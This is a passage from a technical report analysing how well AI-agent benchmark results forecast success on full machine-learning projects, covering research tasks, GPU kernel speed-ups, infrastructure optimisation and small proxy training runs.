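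*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gives agents a harder assignment. Each of its five tasks is based on a 2025 research paper and includes the datasets, evaluation code and existing methods, but not the new method that the paper proposed. The agent has to invent a method that beats the strongest existing one. The five tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, most of which test the method on another dataset or in another setting. An agent built on GPT-5 attempted each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt.

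| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Tool calls that ran without an error | 84.9% |
| Sub-tasks with a valid result, good or bad | 26.5% |
| Runs that beat the strongest existing method | 1 of 15 |

Multiplying the success rates of individual tool calls would give far too low a forecast. If each call succeeds 84.9% of the time, the chance of making 100 calls without an error is less than one in ten million, yet the agent often obtained valid results. Most failed calls are harmless because the agent reads the error message and tries again. A successful call, however, may only have started a training run for a poor idea. The product rule works only if each step is something the project needs, which isn't true of individual tool calls.

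In the winning run, the agent had to explain the predictions of a time-series model. It scored 0.589 on one of the task's two measures, compared with 0.463 for the method in the original paper. On the other measure it scored 0.525, below the 0.573 of the existing method it was supposed to beat. So even the single success depends on how one combines the two scores.

Garikaparthi and colleagues then told the agent the main idea of each removed method. With this hint, it produced valid results for 56.2% of sub-tasks, about twice as many as before. But no hinted run beat the existing method on its main sub-task, so completing more sub-tasks did not bring success on the main goal, which required a method that was better as well as one that ran. The researchers conclude that carrying out an idea limits the agent more than finding one. They also describe agents that kept waiting for jobs that had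 already failed. Counting completed sub-tasks does not reveal this weakness in returning to failed steps.

### A constant chance of failure per hour

The steps in a project are often hard to count, so its length can instead be measured by the time a skilled person would need. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to data that Kwa and colleagues collected on research-engineering tasks of different lengths. He found that the data were fitted well by a very simple model in which the agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of human working time, however much of the task it has already done.

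This is the product rule with minutes as steps. If h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its success rate on a task of length t is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Ord calls h the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay. An agent with a half-life of two hours would succeed on 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. The formula does not include the time the agent itself takes. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, an essay version of the paper, gives one rationale for the model: a task may consist of a series of steps, and failure at any of them can end the attempt.

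The model would let one number, measured on short tasks, predict the success rate on a project of any length. But Ord has since withdrawn its assumption that the chance of failure stays constant throughout a task, and writes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that it probably falls as the task proceeds. If so, agents do better than the model predicts on tasks longer than their half-life, and worse on shorter ones.

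The correction came from a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve, a standard model in the study of survival times. It adds one parameter, κ:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}$$

When κ is 1, this is the original model. When κ is below 1, the chance of failure declines over time. According to *The Half-Life Tax*, a personal web page that models the cost of using agents, Hamilton's estimates of κ are about 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and 0.37 for people. The difference is small on short tasks and very large on long ones, as these calculations for a half-life of two hours show:

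| Task length in human time | κ = 1 | κ = 0.7 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 84% | 77% | 66% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 16% | 31% |
| 16 hours | 0.4% | 5% | 22% |

Lowering κ from 1 to 0.7 changes the forecast for a 16-hour task more than tenfold. Results on short tasks provide little evidence about which value is right, because the curves are close together there. Whole machine-learning projects usually take people days or weeks, and the choice of κ affects the forecast most at those lengths.

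The failure rate can decline even if agents do not get better as they work, as the earlier example of easy and hard projects shows. At the first step, the agent's average success rate is 82%. After six steps without a failure, about 87% of the surviving projects are easy ones, so the success rate at the seventh step is about 92%. The rate rises because most of the hard projects have already failed. If this is the explanation, the flatter curve would not help a forecaster who already knows that a particular project is hard.

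### Projects that can spare an item

All these calculations count a project as a failure if one required item is missing, which is often too strict. The mathematics team could release a useful model without repeating its training run, and a manager might happily accept a project that is 95% finished and ask an engineer to do the rest. If a project can tolerate up to k failures among n equal and independent steps, the rule becomes

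$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}(1-p)^{j}\,p^{\,n-j}$$

The sum adds the chances of exactly zero failures, one failure and so on up to k failures. Allowing even one failure makes a large difference to the success rate. Qiushi Engine met every item in 4 of its 40 projects (10%), missed at most one item in 12 projects (30%) and missed at most two items in 23 projects (58%).

Some checklist items are easier to do without than others. Of the eight projects that missed a single item, two lacked only repeated runs and another lacked only a standard system for comparison. A product team might accept either omission, but a scientific reviewer might reject the paper for it. The checklist items are supposed to be necessary for a valid study, and each project's optional items do not count toward the score. A forecaster has to decide which failures are acceptable before seeing the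 results, because deciding afterward would make it possible to justify almost any completion rate.

Predictions of how agents rank still hold despite most of these problems. The agent with the higher step success rate also has the higher completion rate, both under the product rule and when a project can succeed despite a few failed steps. The product rule also magnifies small differences, so an agent with 95% step success completes about twice as many 13-step projects as one with 90%.

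An agent that gets fewer steps right can still complete more projects if its failures are concentrated in some of them. An agent that gets 82% of steps right in every project completes about 8% of its projects. One that gets 95% right in half of its projects and 55% in the rest averages 75%, but it completes about 26%. Something like this may have happened on E2E-Bench, the simpler version of the AstaBench test. Asta Panda met 70.5% of the requirements there and completed no projects, while Asta CodeScientist met 65.3% and completed 5% (two projects in 40). Two projects are too few to show that CodeScientist was better at completing projects.

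*ResearchGym* contains a similar reversal. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced valid results for 43.2% of sub-tasks, against 26.5% for the GPT-5 agent. But on the main sub-tasks, Claude Code averaged only 0.24 of the published methods' results, against 0.39 for the GPT-5 agent. Claude Code had twice the time and budget, and Garikaparthi and colleagues give no spread for its results, so this too is only weak evidence that an agent can complete more sub-tasks without doing better on the main one.

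Level predictions are much more fragile. Even if the product rule were exactly right, a small error in the step success rate could nearly double the prediction. For 12.7 steps, a rate of 80% gives 6% full completion and a rate of 84% gives 11%. Uneven difficulty, repair and shared causes of failure can each change the result by more than that, and an average score contains no information about any of them. An evaluator can provide some of this information by publishing the number of missed items for every project, as Li and colleagues did. But the evaluator still has to run at least some projects from beginning to end to learn how well the agent works from its own earlier output.

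## Infrastructure: how much a faster part speeds up the whole

The product rule treats each step as either succeeding or failing, which does not fit much infrastructure work. If the mathematics team's kernels are slow, the training run still finishes, only later. To predict how much a faster kernel would help, a forecaster has to know what share of the running time the current one takes. That share bears on the Weight premise, which holds that the parts the tests cover decide the outcome. The premise is easiest to check for infrastructure, because engineers can measure how long each part runs.

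A language model produces each word by running a long series of GPU kernels, programs that each work on thousands of numbers in parallel. One kernel might multiply two matrices and another rescale the result. Each kernel reads its inputs from the GPU's main memory, does its arithmetic and writes the output back. The reading and writing often take longer than the arithmetic. Programmers can therefore save time by fusing kernels, which means combining several operations in one program without sending the intermediate results to main memory.

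### Amdahl's law

Suppose part i of a program takes a share sᵢ of the total running time. If an engineer makes that part σᵢ times faster, its share of the original time falls from sᵢ to sᵢ/σᵢ. Adding up the savings from all the improved parts gives

$$\text{time saved} = \sum_{i} s_i\left(1-\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\right), \qquad \text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{1-\text{time saved}}$$

This is Amdahl's law, after a 1967 paper by Gene Amdahl. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, applied it to kernels that language models write. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on KernelBench's single-operation tasks and excluded four because their correctness check was unreliable. GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91.1% of the remaining 56 tasks. The researchers confirmed that 22 of the new kernels were faster than the best existing version,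 with a median speed-up of 1.235×.

A 1.235× speed-up saves 0.6% of the total time if the operation takes 3% of it, and 7.6% if the operation takes 40%. (The paper's text gives 9% for the second case, but its formula gives 7.6%.) A 10× speed-up on the 3% operation would save only 2.7%. A test that scores speed-ups alone would rank this above the 1.235× speed-up on the 40% operation, even though it saves less time.

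The law also limits the overall speed-up to at most 1/(1 − s), because even reducing a part's time to zero would save only its share s of the total time.

### Where the running time goes

Agarwal and colleagues measured these shares by recording every kernel that ran in seven workloads. They counted a kernel as addressable if it did something like normalisation or table lookup, where a language model might plausibly improve on existing code. They treated the standard libraries for matrix multiplication, convolution and attention (the operation a language model uses to relate each word to the others) as already optimal. The addressable share is the fraction of running time spent in addressable kernels. The last column below gives the speed-up, calculated with Amdahl's law, if all those kernels took no time.

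| Workload | Addressable share | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter language model, generating text | 8.9% | 1.10× |
| 14-billion-parameter language model, training | 16.1% | 1.19× |
| 14-billion-parameter language model, generating text | 16.8% | 1.20× |
| Recommender, training | 41.9% | 1.72× |
| Image classifier, classifying | 46.1% | 1.86× |
| Image classifier, training | 55.3% | 2.24× |
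| Recommender, predicting | 58.2% | 2.39× |

The language models have low addressable shares because they spend most of their time on a few operations that experts have already tuned heavily. When the models generate text, matrix multiplication and attention take about 80% to 86% of the time. A larger model multiplies larger matrices, which lowers the addressable share further. In the 70-billion-parameter model, four matrix kernels alone take 82.8% of the time.

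Training also requires a fixed amount of time for the optimiser step, which updates all the model's parameters. This step takes 18.2% of the 14-billion-parameter model's training time. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that it has to move about 88 gigabytes of data, which should take about 59 milliseconds at the speed of the GPU's memory. They measured 56 milliseconds, so a better kernel for the same update would save almost no time.

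A recommender, which predicts what a user will click on, does much less multiplication. It spends its time looking up users and items in large tables, and one lookup kernel accounts for 37.4% of its prediction time. Agarwal and colleagues wrote 12 recommender tasks to test whether generated kernels would speed up this work. The kernels beat the best existing versions on five of the 12, with a median speed-up of 1.552×. The largest gain, 6.9×, came from one kernel that did the work of eight separate lookups and then joined the results. The researchers project that such kernels would cut the recommender's prediction time by 8.63%.

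The paper projects savings of 1.3% to 2.5% for language models, but those figures seem too high because they reuse the success rate and speed-up from the recommender tasks. Using the KernelBench figures instead gives about 0.6% to 1.2%, in line with the "roughly 1%" in the abstract. If the mathematics team trained a 14-billion-parameter model for ten days, better kernels of this kind would save less than three hours.

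These shares come from one type of GPU and one batch size per workload, and both affect how the running time is divided. The label "already optimal" assumes that agents can't beat the standard matrix libraries. If they can, most of a language model's running time could be reduced. Agents have beaten these libraries in some settings, though usually while working on the whole system.

### Kernels that work alone and fail together

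Amdahl's law assumes that a kernel that is twice as fast in a test will also be twice as fast, and still correct, inside the model. *FASTKERNELS* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this by putting agents' kernels back into the models that the tasks came from. The benchmark has 384 tasks from 47 model designs: 108 single operations, 155 fused operators, 74 layers or blocks, and the 47 complete models. The code for a layer calls the fused operators, which call the single operations. The benchmark measures an agent's speed-up against the kernels in production software such as vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models.

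The researchers tested five agents on 132 operators from 11 of the models. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are general coding agents. KDA and AKO are systems for kernel work built around such agents, and both were part of successful entries in a 2026 kernel-writing contest. Dr. Kernel is a language model trained to write kernels. The agents ran for 6,900 hours in total.

In a standalone test, the agent's kernel runs with production versions of everything it calls. All the agents except Dr. Kernel achieved average speed-ups of about 1.6× to 6.5× in this test, depending on the agent and the level. In a composed test, the agent's own kernels run together. Of the 71 layer-level kernels that matched or beat production code in the standalone test, 26 (37%) gave wrong results in the composed test, including 13 of Codex's 18.

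This can happen in at least two ways. A standalone check allows each kernel a small numerical error, and the errors of several kernels can add up. A lower-level kernel may also return data in a form that differs slightly from the production version's and that the kernel above it can't handle. Combining kernels also reduced speed. The speedup from Claude Code's kernel for the main body of YOLOv10, a model that detects objects in images, fell from 30.3× to 7.2×.

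Agents did better in a third arrangement, where they finished the lower-level kernels first and then built the higher-level ones on top of them. This produced 80 layer-level kernels that were both correct and fast in combination, compared with 45 when the agents wrote each level separately. So part of the 37% failure rate comes from developing the kernels separately, and a team that lets an agent work through the levels in order should expect fewer failures.

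Oliaro and colleagues then installed the winning kernels in the 11 complete models. With five agents and two sets of kernels per agent, this made 110 trials, and the model ran correctly in 22 of them (20%). Two problems caused 86% of the failures whose cause the researchers identified:

- Some kernels conflicted with the compiler. Production software passes the model's code through a compiler that follows it from one operation to the next and merges them where it can. Several agents had written kernels that call separate C++ code, which the compiler can't follow. A standalone test never compiles the surrounding model, so the conflict does not appear.
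- Others crashed on unfamiliar input sizes. A serving program groups whatever requests arrive, so the size of its inputs keeps changing. The kernel test used at most five cases per operator, and a kernel could pass all five and still crash on another size.

A few kernels passed every check but then ruined the output without crashing. One set made the image generator FLUX produce pictures that contained only texture.

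When a model crashed or gave badly wrong output, the evaluation software removed the faulty kernel and tried again. The remaining kernels changed the speed of the complete models by factors of only 0.96 to 1.25. Some of the difference from the 6.5× average comes from removing kernels, and some from Amdahl's law. That average also counts every operator equally, however little time the model spends on it. The gains were largest where the rewritten kernels took up most of the running time, reaching 2.2× for YOLOv10. Language-model serving, the result that matters most to the mathematics team, stayed within 6% of its original speed.

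### When the better kernel writer ranks lower

Kernel results also poorly predicted how the agents ranked on complete models. The table uses the kernels that each agent developed separately. The overall score multiplies the average speed-up, the average correctness of the output, and the share of models whose output stays close enough to the original.

| Agent | Correct layer kernels (of 21) | Their average speed-up | Models with valid output (of 11) | Whole-model speed-up | Overall score |
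|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKO | 18 | 6.48× | 7 | 1.15× | 0.42 |
| Claude Code | 20 | 4.74× | 6 | 1.09× | 0.35 |
| KDA | 20 | 3.05× | 11 | 1.13× | 1.11 |
| Codex | 19 | 2.92× | 5 | 0.96× | 0.11 |
| Dr. Kernel | 4 | 0.97× | 9 | 0.98× | 0.63 |

Oliaro and colleagues emphasise that Claude Code matched or beat KDA on correctness and average speed-up at every level, yet KDA's overall score was three times as high because all 11 of its models gave valid output. Both systems use the same Claude model, but KDA adds a procedure for planning and reviewing the work. The gap in overall score therefore comes from how the two systems organise the work, a difference that standalone kernel scores did not show.

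Dr. Kernel was by far the weakest kernel writer, but it came second on the overall score. It had few winning kernels to install, so it had fewer chances to break a model. An agent that submitted nothing would score about 1.00, and only KDA did better. The other agents' low scores therefore mostly reflect damage to models that worked before.

The kernel tests misrank the agents more for some outcomes than for others. Across the five agents, layer-level speed-up has a rank correlation of −0.1 with overall score and 0.8 with whole-model speed-up, although the second figure falls to 0.3 if fused operators are used instead of layers. Five agents are too few to give much weight to any of these figures, and the whole-model speed-up excludes models that gave invalid output. Still, the figures suggest that kernel tests may help predict which agent's working kernels will be fastest, but that they are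 of little help in predicting whose kernels will work.

The overall score is arguably too harsh. When a model crashed, the evaluation software just removed the kernel, whereas an engineer would have sent the error message back to the agent. The 20% figure measures success on the first attempt at installation, without the repairs that made a large difference to full completion in research projects.

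### Cases where kernel gains carried over

*FlashInfer-Bench* (Xing, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the ranking did hold. Three versions of one normalisation kernel, one from an expert library and two written by language models from 2025, were each installed in a program serving Llama-3.1-8B. With 64 requests at once, the kernels took 0.0112, 0.0160 and 0.0247 milliseconds on their own, and the complete requests took 934, 939 and 1,055 milliseconds respectively.

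Xing and colleagues conclude that kernel efficiency translates directly into the efficiency of the whole system. In their tests, requests took longer with slower kernels, but the increase was not proportional. The second kernel was 43% slower than the first and added about 0.5% to the request time, while the third was 121% slower than the first and added 13%. Each figure is an average of only four requests.

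*KERNELSHIFT* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains on Arm CPUs. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Fable 5.1 model, rewrote 18 matrix-multiplication kernels for two small language models. The new kernels averaged 1.5× the speed of those in llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models. With the new kernels, the models read a prompt 1.30× to 1.57× faster, and their accuracy at predicting text did not change. The GPU study treated matrix multiplication as already optimal, so what counts as addressable depends on the hardware and on how well earlier engineers had tuned the code for it.

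The same kernels made the models only 1.04× to 1.10× faster at writing their answers. A model can process all the words of a prompt together, but it writes one word at a time and has to read its parameters from memory again for each one, so faster arithmetic probably speeds up writing less. The mathematics model would write long solutions to short problems, so it would mostly get the smaller speedup.

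A wider comparison by Huang and colleagues suggests a general reason why kernel tests overstate the benefit to whole systems. For 79 kernels, they compared experts' speed-ups over simple code with agents' speed-ups over the experts' code. The rank correlation was −0.69, so agents tended to gain most where experts had gained least. For example, the llama.cpp version of one normalisation kernel was only 1.3× faster than simple code, and agents typically achieved a further 6× speed-up. On two kinds of matrix kernel that experts had made 25 to 29 times faster, agents typically reached only 57% to 69% of the expert speed. Engineers tend to work hardest on the parts that take the most time, so agents' largest speed-ups are likely to be on parts that matter less to the speed of the whole system.

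One way around this is to measure the whole model while optimising its parts. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first records how long each module of a model takes to run, then has an agent rewrite the slowest ones. It keeps a new kernel only if the complete model becomes faster and still gives correct results. Across ten language models, the average speed-up was 3.91× on one type of GPU and 6.98× on a newer type.

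These figures are much higher than those for FastKernels, mainly because the starting point was slower. Zeng and colleagues compared their results with PyTorch running one operation at a time, which few companies would use to serve a model. A single module's speedup also does not predict the whole model's. A module from the RecurrentGemma family ran 6.85× faster in its own test, but the two complete RecurrentGemma models became only 1.83× and 1.24× faster on the same type of GPU. The complete Qwen3 models became 2.19× and 3.03× faster, more than the 2.01× measured for one attention module, presumably because the system had also improved other parts.

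Zeng and colleagues also explain how a kernel that is faster in a standalone test can slow a model down. They tested a new version of a layer from an image model on fresh data, which the GPU had to fetch from main memory. The new version was much faster because it fetched that data more efficiently. Inside the model, however, the previous layer had just produced the data, so it was still in the GPU's small, fast cache. The original layer could read it quickly from there, so the new version lost its advantage and the complete model became slower. Amdahl's law still holds in this case, but the σ measured in the standalone test is the wrong value to use.

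### Giving the agent the whole stack

In *RSIBench-Infra*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a working system and let them change almost any of its software. The benchmark has 16 tasks on speeding up a model as it answers requests and four on speeding up training. The largest tasks use 32 processors. The agent starts from the official instructions for running the model and has eight hours. A separate program then installs the agent's changes in a clean copy of the system, checks the quality of the output and measures the whole system's speed.

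Seven agents produced 130 scored results, of which 86 (66.2%) achieved a speed-up of more than 1.10× over the starting system. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, passed that threshold in 16 of 20 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.33×. Claude Opus 5.5 passed it in eight of its ten scored tasks. Wu and colleagues excluded its other ten runs, which ended when Anthropic's safety filter blocked the requests. The other five agents passed the threshold in 50% to 70% of their tasks.

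This is a much better picture of agents' infrastructure skills than the FastKernels result, and the two are compatible. In RSIBench-Infra, an agent could run the complete system after each change and undo whatever did not help. Only four of the 130 submissions failed to deploy. The agents could also choose where to look for savings, and many of the successful changes had little to do with writing kernels:

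| Type of change | Submissions | More than 1.10× faster |
|---|---|---|
| Use of memory for earlier results | 39 | 31 |
| Compiling or replaying groups of operations | 35 | 31 |
| Guessing several words ahead and then checking them | 23 | 22 |
| Fusing operations | 20 | 15 |
| New or retuned matrix kernels | 15 | 15 |
| Batch sizes in training | 7 | 1 |

Some of these changes were just better settings. On one task, DeepSeek V4 Flash increased how many words the system guesses ahead. On the largest task, Astra changed how the system divides the model among 32 GPUs. An agent would get no credit for either change on a kernel test. All 15 submissions that changed the matrix kernels in the table passed the mark, which is further evidence that agents can sometimes improve heavily tuned operations. But most submissions combined several changes, so the table does not show how much each one contributed.

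Wu and colleagues ran each agent only once per task, so small differences between agents may be due to chance. They also could not identify any new optimisation in seven results above the 1.10× mark. Some of the measured gains may therefore come from variation between runs or differences in starting conditions.

The nine submissions that scored zero were the four failed deployments, four that failed the quality check, and one that reviewers rejected for breaking the rules. Three of the four quality failures came from training tasks, which account for only 26 of the 130 results. In one, Qwen3.8-Max made fine-tuning about 1.25× faster but failed the check, which compares the model's error and the size of its updates with those of the original run to confirm that training still behaves as before. With so few failures this may be chance, but mistakes in training are also harder to detect. An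 agent that speeds up a finished model can compare the outputs immediately, whereas a subtle change to training may not show until the model is complete.

Wu and colleagues did not give the same agents a separate kernel test, so we can't tell whether Astra's kernel scores would have predicted its lead on whole systems. On the 16 tasks that involve running a model, the agents' instructions also included a procedure for finding the slowest parts, testing improvements separately and then checking the whole system. An agent that had to work out this procedure itself might do worse.

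### Keeping a long run alive

A training system has to survive hardware faults as well as run fast. In a run on many GPUs, the GPUs work in step, so one failure can stop them all. Suppose each GPU fails once in 50,000 hours (an invented figure). The mathematics team, with eight GPUs, would expect a failure about every nine months, and a company with 1,000 GPUs would expect one every 50 hours.

After a failure, the run restarts from the last saved checkpoint. If the company saves a checkpoint every ten hours, each failure loses five hours of work on average. This is about 10% of the running time, roughly what a 1.10× speed-up would save. Saving every two hours cuts the loss to about 2%, plus the time it takes to write the files.

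An agent could therefore save as much time by choosing a sensible checkpoint schedule as by writing excellent kernels, but a short test would not show whether it can choose one. Even the training tasks in RSIBench-Infra time only a short stretch of work and leave out routine checkpointing.

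## Data and training: whether small experiments carry over to large runs

A team can time a new kernel in minutes, but it can only learn how good a dataset is by training a model on it. If the mathematics team has ten candidate datasets, a full training run on each would cost too much. It will probably train a small model on each one and use the best-performing dataset for the large run. Engineers also use these small runs, called proxy runs, to choose training settings. According to *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), data teams at frontier AI companies routinely compare datasets this way, then hand the best one to a separate team that tunes the large run.

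Most tests of agents on data and training also use small runs. For an eight-task version of FML-bench, Zou and colleagues chose only problems whose baseline methods finish within two hours. Forecasting a large project from such scores relies on the Transfer premise, that test results carry over to the project.

A team can use a small model to choose between datasets if the datasets rank in the same order with both the small and large models, even if the small model performs worse.

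### When the small run favours the wrong dataset

Engineers usually judge a training run by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better. As compute grows, loss tends to fall along a curve that flattens toward a floor. Suppose x is a run's compute divided by that of the small run, and two invented datasets give these losses:

$$L_A(x) = 1.80 + 0.60\,x^{-0.2}, \qquad L_B(x) = 1.70 + 0.75\,x^{-0.2}$$

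The first number in each formula is the floor on the loss, and the second term is the part that more compute can still remove.

| Compute relative to the small run | Loss with A | Loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 2.45 |
| 7.6 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 100 | 2.04 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.95 | 1.89 |

A team might find that training on dataset A gives better results than dataset B in a small run but worse results in a large one. This could happen if B contains harder and more varied problems, which a small model learns slowly but a large one can use. Repeating the small run would only make the team more confident in A, even though B is better for the large run.

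The same reversal can affect a comparison of agents. If one agent picks A and another picks B, the first scores higher in a bounded experiment at x = 1, but the second would deliver the better model in a project a thousand times larger.

### Fitting a curve through several sizes

The team could have predicted the reversal by also training on each dataset with 1% and 10% of the small run's compute, which would have used only 11% more compute. B trails A by 0.28 at the smallest size, 0.14 at the next and 0.05 in the small run itself (x = 1), so the gap shrinks as compute grows. Three exact measurements per dataset are enough to calculate both curves and the point where they cross.

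Real measurements are not exact. If the team had measured B's loss at x = 1 as 2.47 instead of 2.45, the fitted curve would predict 1.97 at x = 1,000, which is worse than A's 1.95. An error of less than 1% in one measurement would lead the team back to the wrong dataset. More runs over a wider range reduce this risk. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) trained 53 models per dataset over a thousandfold range of compute, because runs at a single size cannot show whether a gain from better data will last, grow or reverse.

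Curves also fail if the large run does not follow the pattern of the small ones. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, studied how often to repeat scarce data, a choice the mathematics team would face if it had only a few good textbooks. They mixed 100 million tokens of specialised text with general web text and varied the number of passes over the specialised text. Because they kept the specialised share at 80%, more passes also meant a longer run.

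Training for 16 passes over Proof-Pile-2, a collection of mathematical text, worked better than eight for a model with 50 million parameters, but eight worked better at 80 million. Wang and Kanamori confirmed the reversal at 520 million parameters, where eight passes gave the lower loss in all 12 paired comparisons with half as much training. Repetition may harm larger models more because they memorise repeated text more easily.

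The best number of passes did not simply keep falling as models grew. One of the formulas that Wang and Kanamori fitted to the smaller models predicted that four passes would be best for the 520-million-parameter model, but four did worse than eight. They had more success using the small runs to make a shortlist. For collections of medical and legal text, they picked three of seven candidate numbers of passes before training the 520-million-parameter models, and both shortlists contained the best one. They estimate that this procedure would cost about 66% less than training the large model with all seven. A shortlist works even when the forecast is slightly wrong, but it requires more than one large run.

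A team can also fit its curve to the wrong measure. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes a search for the best batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. The developers fitted curves to the loss on unused documents from their training collection, then tested the predicted best size in a run of 2 trillion tokens. A model trained with half that batch size scored slightly higher on later tests, 64.44% against 63.98%.

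That difference could easily be chance. A greater concern is that rankings by this loss had an agreement score of only 42% with rankings by test results. The developers responded by measuring loss on other text, including benchmark data, and averaging the predictions from several of the best candidates. The choice of text can also move the point where two training curves cross, as *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) shows for models that read bytes and models that read tokens. Training larger models would not solve the problem, because the team would still be optimising a loss that does not track the results it wants.

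### How often the small winner wins

The largest public check of small runs as guides to data is by Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets. With three random starting points for each combination, this made 1,050 models, although they stopped most of the repeat runs early. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, and for each pair the researchers checked whether the dataset that won at a small size also won at 1 billion parameters:

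$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs with the same winner at both sizes}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Training runs with 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two datasets would do better in the large runs for about 80% of 300 pairs, averaged over ten multiple-choice tests. Guessing would give 50%. The small runs used roughly 2% of the compute of the large ones. Their predictions are useful to a team that has to choose a dataset, but they were wrong for about 60 pairs.

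Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting curves through several model sizes, and none led to better decisions than testing a single small size with the same compute. They write that the curves appear to cross often, but that real crossings are hard to tell from noise. Two of their largest models trained on the same data could easily differ by a couple of percentage points. In the invented example, the benefit of fitting curves depended on precise measurements, and these tests were probably too noisy.

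How well small runs predict large ones also depends on what the team wants the large model to do. Small models predicted results well on ARC Easy, a school science test, but were almost no help on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. Magnusson and colleagues found that on the more predictable tests, scores varied little between repeated runs or differed widely between datasets. *Signal and Noise* (2025) starts from a similar hypothesis, that rankings are more likely to change when scores are noisy or close together.

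On two coding tests, the small models solved too few problems to rank the datasets. When the researchers instead measured the probability that a small model assigned to the correct answer, decision accuracy rose from near chance to about 80%. On two mathematics tests, this measure still did not predict which datasets would produce more correct answers at 1 billion parameters, the result the mathematics team cares about most. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), which uses the same 25 datasets, also describes test accuracy in small models as noisy or at chance.

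*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) offers more encouraging evidence. It compares models of 57 million and 760 million parameters trained on the same datasets. Their losses correlated highly even though the small models used 175 times less compute, but the strength of the correlation varied with the test text and the size of the small model. Even with a high correlation, small runs can rank many pairs of datasets in the wrong order if the two datasets in each pair give nearly the same loss. Choosing the slightly worse dataset in such a pair does little harm, but decision accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally, so it can make small runs look riskier than they are.

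The large models in these comparisons have at most about 1 billion parameters, so the results can't show whether the ranking of two datasets reverses in larger models.

### A better filter that needs another learning rate

The *DataDecide* experiments used the same training settings for every dataset at a given model size. Wang and colleagues argue that this is the wrong comparison, because a real team tunes the settings of the large run to its data. In their experiments, the most important setting was the learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the model's parameters.

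Researchers trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a widely used collection of web text, and on a version with more of its repeated passages removed. At one ordinary learning rate, the original gave lower loss and better results on later tests, but at a slightly higher rate, the version with fewer repeats did better. A team's choice of dataset would therefore have depended on which learning rate it happened to use.

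Wang and colleagues explain the reversal by looking at a single update. If η is the learning rate, the change in loss on the test text is approximately

$$\Delta L \approx -\eta\,a + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,c$$

Here a measures how well the update from the training data points toward lower loss on the test text, and c measures how sharply the loss curves along that direction. When c is large, large steps overshoot. Suppose one dataset has a = 1.0 and c = 8, and another has a = 0.9 and c = 4. At a step size of η = 0.01, the first dataset reduces the loss more, by 0.0096 against 0.0088. At η = 0.1, the second reduces it more, by 0.070 against 0.060.

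When the learning rate η is very small, the second term almost disappears and the ranking depends on a. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest training the small models at a learning rate ten to a hundred times lower than usual. They tested this on 23 datasets, comparing the small models with larger ones whose settings they tuned separately for each dataset. At standard rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75. At the tiny rates, it rose above 0.92 for all three kinds of small model. The method has a mathematical proof only for a much simpler kind of model, and the experiments covered only training that passes over the data once.

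A tiny learning rate makes the small model worse, which is fine if the team will discard it. But an agent in a bounded experiment is scored on the small model's performance, so it has an incentive to tune the small run as well as it can rather than use the settings that would best predict the large run.

The interaction also causes trouble for tests of separate components. Suppose the mathematics team starts with loosely filtered data and the lower learning rate, and the losses (again invented) are as follows:

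| | Lower learning rate | Higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loose filter | 2.50 | 2.56 |
| Strict filter | 2.53 | 2.46 |

The strict filter and the higher learning rate give the best model when used together, but tests of single tasks would mark each as a failure, because a test of data filtering fixes the learning rate and a test of tuning fixes the dataset. An agent that improved each part separately would never find the combination, while one that could change both might.

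A single edit can also combine changes of this kind unintentionally. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of agents that improved the training of a small language model in runs of 300 seconds. The largest gain from added capacity came from widening the network, which raised the parameter count from 50 million to 94 million. The code sets the learning rate partly from the width, so the same edit also corrected a learning rate that had been too low. An engineer can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain would remain in a large run whose learning rate was already right. Some of the other improvements worked by fitting more updates into the 300 seconds, which may matter less in a run lasting weeks.

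### Agents that improve one component

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to test whether improvements transfer. In each of its 140 tasks, which span 12 areas of machine learning, the agent must invent a better version of one component, such as an optimiser or a part of a network. The agent sees the complete code of at least three strong human methods. It may edit only the component, while the number of passes over the data, the batch size and the scoring code stay within fixed limits. The benchmark rejects models above a size limit, because otherwise an agent could raise its score just by making the model bigger.

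Every method has to work in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. The task score is the geometric mean of the results, so a gain in one setting cannot make up for a complete failure in another. Scores run from 0 to 100, and on an ordinary measure the worst human method gets 0 and the best gets 50. The best human methods average 42.6 rather than 50, partly because different methods do best in different settings.

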